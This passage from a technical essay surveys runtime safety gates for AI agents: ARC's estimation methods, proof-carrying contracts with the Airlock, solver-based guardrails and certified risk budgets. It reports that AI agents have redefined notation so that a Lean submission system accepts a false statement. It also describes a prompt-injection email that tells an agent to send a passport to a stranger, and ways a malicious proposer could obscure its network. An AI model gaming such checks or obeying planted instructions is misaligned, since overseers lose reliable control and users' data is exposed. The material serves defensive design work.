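The estimator may have to take parts of the explanation on trust, so the explanation isn't a certificate either. If training happened to select a network with unusually bad luck, the explanation may include this as a claim that has no short check. *Competing with sampling* considers a version with explanations that can be checked, but this would multiply the running time by the size of the network's parameters, which Alignment Research Center researchers don't expect to be feasible. They intend the explanation to come from a program that follows the training, whereas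 a gate would get it from an untrusted proposer.

The clearest results so far are for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate the average output without running the network on any input. They start with the mean and variance of the inputs and track how these and other statistics, including some that describe how several units vary together, change from layer to layer. For a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, their best method reaches an error of about ε in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial units and small enough errors. In tests on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, the method was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient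 when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a unit's input would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities of around two in a million, their typical error was under 30%, while that many samples would almost always give an estimate of zero. But the errors are averages over many random networks, and the method gives no upper limit on the risk for any particular network.

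The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that are competitive with sampling on other random problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas. These results concern estimates for typical formulas, so they don't contradict the evidence that exact counts lack short certificates in the worst case.

Depth is still a problem. ARC and the company AIcrowd ran a contest in 2026 to find better estimators for random networks. The first phase used networks with 32 layers, and the best methods were mostly variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, the organisers chose wider networks with 16 layers to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

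A gate would have to handle trained networks, for which these methods have no good guarantees. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make complicated relationships between units important, while the current method tracks only the simplest ones. The method also often takes longer to run than sampling, even though it needs fewer arithmetic operations, because nobody has optimised the code.

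A dishonest proposer could make the analysis even harder. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer is to record the structure as it forms during training, so a gate that relied on this method would need access to the training of any network the proposer supplied.

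## Checking every action within a time limit

Checking Tomar's proof about 3 × 3 matrices took the equivalent of 55 years on one processor. The time matters little because a theorem needs checking only once. A gate, however, has to check every action before it happens, usually with the world in a different state, and a late decision may be useless or dangerous.

### Deadlines, changing facts and timeouts

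According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), AI agents that use software tools take between about 100 milliseconds and several seconds per action, mostly to run the model and wait for the tools. A check of a few milliseconds would not noticeably slow these agents, but the 20 seconds that Badings and colleagues' checker needs for one neural certificate would. A robot whose motors need 100 commands a second has less than 10 milliseconds to check each one.

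Even a correct approval can also become invalid before the action runs, because the facts, the policy or somebody's authority has changed, as Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues point out in *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026). Their system records what each approval relied on and checks again at dispatch. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, 15 approvals became invalid after they were issued. The system held back 14 of those actions and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. In *ZeroGate* (2026), an agent obtains approvals ahead of time. Each covers one exact action and works once, so at the last moment the gate only checks that the request matches and the approval is still valid and unused.

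The gate needs a rule for checks that don't finish in time. The training setup in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) limits each verification to 30 or 90 seconds, depending on the language, and counts a timeout as a failure to verify. This is harmless in training because an AI that is learning to write code can try again. A gate can safely reject late proofs only if doing nothing is safe. A payment can usually wait, but a robot already rolling toward the forbidden zone keeps rolling while the gate withholds its next command.

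*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that when an agent uses an unverified skill, its reversible actions go through a buffer and its irreversible ones wait for a person. But people are slower than proof checkers, so a moving robot would still need a fallback action proved safe in advance.

### A travel contract with a proof for every call

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi apply proof checking to ordinary actions such as payments and bookings. An agent runs in an isolated environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only by calling tools. It must send a proof with each call, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof passes.

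The Airlock writes the statement that the agent must prove. It uses a condition C(s), which is true when state s respects the contract, and a model D of the tool. D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through state s′, including states halfway through the call and changes that other people cause meanwhile. The agent sees only part of the state, called its view. The statement is that, for every state s that fits the view and satisfies C,

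- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′
- C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′).

The first condition is needed because if the model didn't cover a call, there would be no s′ to test, so the second condition would automatically be true.

The agent must not write the statement it has to prove, because it could choose an easier one. It could also redefine the notation so that the text of the right statement means "true", as AI agents have already done to a Lean submission system. The Airlock can prevent this by building the statement directly in the kernel's language, where the agent's notation has no effect.

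In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate, and it may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an AI model and prompt that both sides chose beforehand. For a booking of up to q euros, the budget part of the statement reduces to

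amount already committed + q ≤ 2,000.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement is false and no proof of it can pass. The hotel then gets a rating of 5, and asking for the rating again returns the same recorded value. Later the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock only checks proofs, so it doesn't have to recognise a bribe or a malicious email.

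A fixed limit of 600 euros per night would also protect the budget and be even easier to check. But it would block a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, even though the total is only 1,900 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their statement is the most permissive safe test possible, given the tool models and what the agent can see.

The Airlock counts committed money as spent, before any charge arrives. For example, it records a limit of 900 euros in its ledger before it requests a payment instruction with that limit from the payment provider. If it waited for charges to arrive, the agent could make three bookings of 900 euros before the first charge appeared. The provider must still respect the limits, and the Airlock can't prove that it will.

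### Keeping a contract safe while a proof is checked

The Airlock measures its deadline in steps of a control routine that runs while the agent prepares its proof and the kernel checks it. Each request specifies a number n and the view that the proof is based on. The proof must show that the call is still safe after up to n control steps, and the Airlock runs the call only if it accepts the proof within n steps. A larger n gives the agent more time, but the proof must cover more ways the world might have changed.

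The control routine also handles the case where waiting is unsafe. Suppose an agent runs cloud computing jobs with a budget of 1,000 euros. The jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute and take up to 5 minutes to shut down, so the contract keeps 10 euros in reserve. If the routine checks the bill once a minute, it can wait another minute only when

bill + 2 × (1 + 5) ≤ 1,000,

which means a bill of at most 988 euros. At 989 euros it shuts the jobs down, and the final bill is at most 999. A late proof therefore can't break the budget. The proof that the routine works is itself checked only once, before the contract starts.

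Ciliberto and colleagues formalised their framework and its results in Lean. Their main theorem is that the contract holds at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the tool models cover everything that can happen, that the control routine is safe, and that the Airlock runs as specified. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but it can't check whether a real hotel or payment provider behaves like its model.

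They give no timings, but they say a future evaluation should measure, among other things, how long it takes to find and check proofs and how many requests expire. The Airlock's checking routine has no fixed limit on time or memory, and it abandons an unfinished check only when a new request arrives. A proof that took too long to check would miss its window and authorise nothing, but checking it might use up the memory that the control routine needs. Counters like Keel's would prevent that.

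The travel contract also avoids the main difficulty with risk, because the tool models list possible outcomes but not their probabilities. On either route, the delivery robot could end up in the forbidden zone. A contract that forbids the zone would therefore block both routes, even the long one with its 0.1% chance of a slide, and the robot would never leave the bay.

### Gates that run a solver

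*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that needs no proof from the agent. The gate turns each proposed action into logical conditions and gives them to Z3, an SMT solver, together with the current state and the safety rules. If the conditions contradict one another, the gate blocks the action.

In one test, an agent may transfer at most 500 in total. After transfers of 300 and 150, another transfer of 100 would break the limit by bringing the total to 550, so the agent can't get around the limit by splitting a large payment into small ones. The agent also can't raise the limit, because that requires privilege level 10 and the agent has level 1. The Z3 solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision on average, while a language model acting as judge took about 15 seconds.

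This gate has to search for a proof as well as check it. Z3 is fast on a handful of simple conditions but can take exponential time on harder ones, and the agent has some influence over which conditions Z3 receives. The trusted base also has to include the whole solver, whereas for a gate that receives proofs it only has to include a checker.

The method also depends on each action having exactly one outcome. Suppose a transfer of 490 carries an unknown fee between 0 and 20. The conditions can all hold if the fee is 0, so the gate would allow a payment that could reach 510. To cover every case, the gate would have to use Z3 to check whether any outcome breaks the limit, which is closer to what the Airlock requires the agent to prove. Wu and colleagues also assume in their safety proof that a blocked action leaves the state unchanged, which is reasonable for a bank balance but not for a moving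 robot.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), by Koomullil, uses Lean for simpler claims. Each action has a precondition, such as "the file belongs to the user and is more than 30 days old", and a postcondition that the system tests after the action. A program can evaluate these conditions directly, so the certificate saves the gate little work and is more useful as a record for auditors. The postcondition test also comes too late to stop an irreversible action.

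Koomullil tested such a gate on 18 unsafe file operations. It blocked 12, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked five. The gate missed the other six because its conditions didn't cover them. Five were deletions within the permitted number, and one moved a recent file, which no rule for that task prohibited.

The next table includes two more gates. *VIGIL* (2026) describes one that uses a language model to translate written instructions into conditions for a solver. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns a written company policy into fixed rules for an agent's tools.

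| Gate | Work while the agent runs | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Ciliberto and colleagues | The kernel checks the agent's proof | None given |
| Koomullil | The kernel checks a certificate | Typically under 100 milliseconds |
| Wu and colleagues | A solver looks for a contradiction | 0.44 milliseconds on average |
| *VIGIL* | A language model translates and a solver decides | 4.38 seconds per run, 92.5% of it for the translation |
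| Yu and colleagues | The gate evaluates fixed rules | Microseconds |

The first three gates cover every case their models allow, and their proofs or solvers give yes-or-no answers about rules, not bounds on probabilities.

### Doing the expensive check in advance

Yu and colleagues' gate is fast because most of the work happens before the agent starts. A language model proposes rules, and a program looks for ones that can't work. One proposed rule blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the tools for logging in. For an airline's policy, only 10 of 79 rules were kept. With those 10 in place, the share of state-changing actions that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. These checks find badly formed rules but don't prove that the remaining ones are enough for safety.

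Engineers can also prove once, in advance, that some condition, called an invariant, stays true whatever happens, as with the reserve for shutting down cloud jobs. A shield applies the same idea to an untrusted controller. An analysis of the model identifies the safe actions beforehand, and the shield blocks or replaces any others. A supermartingale certificate extends this approach to probabilities.

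Take the robot in the corridor again, x metres from its dock, with the forbidden zone at 10 metres. Its certificate

V(x) = e^(1.5(x − 10))

falls by 1.5% on average at every step home, so heading home can serve as the fallback.

An untrusted proposer can now suggest other moves. The gate calculates the average of V after the proposed move and allows the move if that average is no higher than V is now. Otherwise, or if time runs out, the robot heads home. V then never rises on average, whatever the proposer suggests, so the risk from 1 metre stays below V(1), which is 0.00014%. Each decision takes a few arithmetic operations. If V is a neural network, the gate has to bound the average of V after one move from one state, and the 20-second check of the whole grid is still done offline.

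A new position, a new proposer or a stricter limit on the risk doesn't affect the proof. Even if the zone moves to 9 metres, V only has to be multiplied by about 4.5 to make it equal 1 at the new edge. The average still falls by 1.5%, but the bound on the risk is about 4.5 times as high.

A change in how the robot moves is more serious. If the floor gets more slippery and a step home can carry the robot 1.2 metres outward instead of 1, V rises by 25% on average and the certificate no longer holds, because it has enough slack for only one extra centimetre. Someone then has to find and prove a new one. Here e^(x − 10) works, but it bounds the risk from 1 metre at about 0.012%, nearly 90 times the old bound. Engineers who expect the floor to vary can prove the certificate for a range of conditions from the start and accept a looser bound.

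When a finite model changes, the checker may have to repeat only part of its work, because each inequality involves one state and its possible successors. If one of the 100 positions in the warehouse with 20 doors becomes slippery, the checker has to recheck about a million states, which takes half a minute instead of 52 minutes. But if the old numbers no longer satisfy the inequalities there, the proposer may have to raise them at neighbouring positions too.

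### A risk budget for a million actions

Suppose an operator accepts a 1% chance that at least one of a million actions causes harm. That chance is at most the sum of the actions' separate risks, so limiting each risk to one in 100 million is enough. If the actions were independent, the limit could be only half a percent higher.

Sampling can't support limits this low for each action. By the formula for runs without failure, 99% confidence requires about 460 million runs per action, or more than five days at a millisecond per run. And 99% confidence in each test isn't 99% confidence in all of them. If a proposer offered a million actions just over the limit, about 10,000 would pass. To keep the chance of even one such mistake to 1%, each test may err only once in 100 million times. That takes

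ln(10⁸)/10⁻⁸ ≈ 1.84 billion

runs per action, or about three weeks.

The operator needs fewer runs if it limits only the overall chance that an action passes the tests and then causes harm. For an action with risk q and n test runs, that chance is q(1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most about 1/(2.718n) for any q. About 37 million runs are therefore enough to keep it to one in 100 million. But that still takes ten hours per action, and every attempt counts toward the million, including those the gate rejects.

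Proved bounds can be added without any loss of confidence, and they don't have to be equal. The gate can keep a ledger of risk, like the Airlock's ledger of money, and deduct each action's certified risk before the action runs. A budget of 1% would cover nine deliveries on the robot's long route, at 1/951 each, and the gate would block the tenth. No method of checking can change that, because the risk is real and recurs with every delivery.

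A single certificate for the whole sequence can help a great deal when most actions add no risk. Suppose the robot in the corridor runs a million errands, each starting 1 metre from the dock and ending when the robot gets home. V falls on average during each errand and rises only when a new one starts, by at most V(1). The total risk is therefore at most a million times V(1), however many steps the errands take. The 1% budget covers only about 7,300 errands if the zone begins at 10 metres, but it covers all million if the zone begins at 13.3 metres, because V(1) is then just under one in 100 million.

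The same certificate can determine how much of a budget to deduct for a move that the strict rule would forbid. Suppose an operator sets aside a separate 1% budget for such moves, and the proposer proposes moving the robot outward by a random distance between −0.5 and 2.5 metres. The move multiplies V by 9.3 on average, and the gate deducts the increase from the budget. With the zone at 13.3 metres, the increase is about 8 in 100 million when the robot is 1 metre from the dock, so the gate could allow more than 100,000 such moves. At 10 metres, the deduction would be 5.9%, which exceeds the 1% budget, so the gate would refuse the move.
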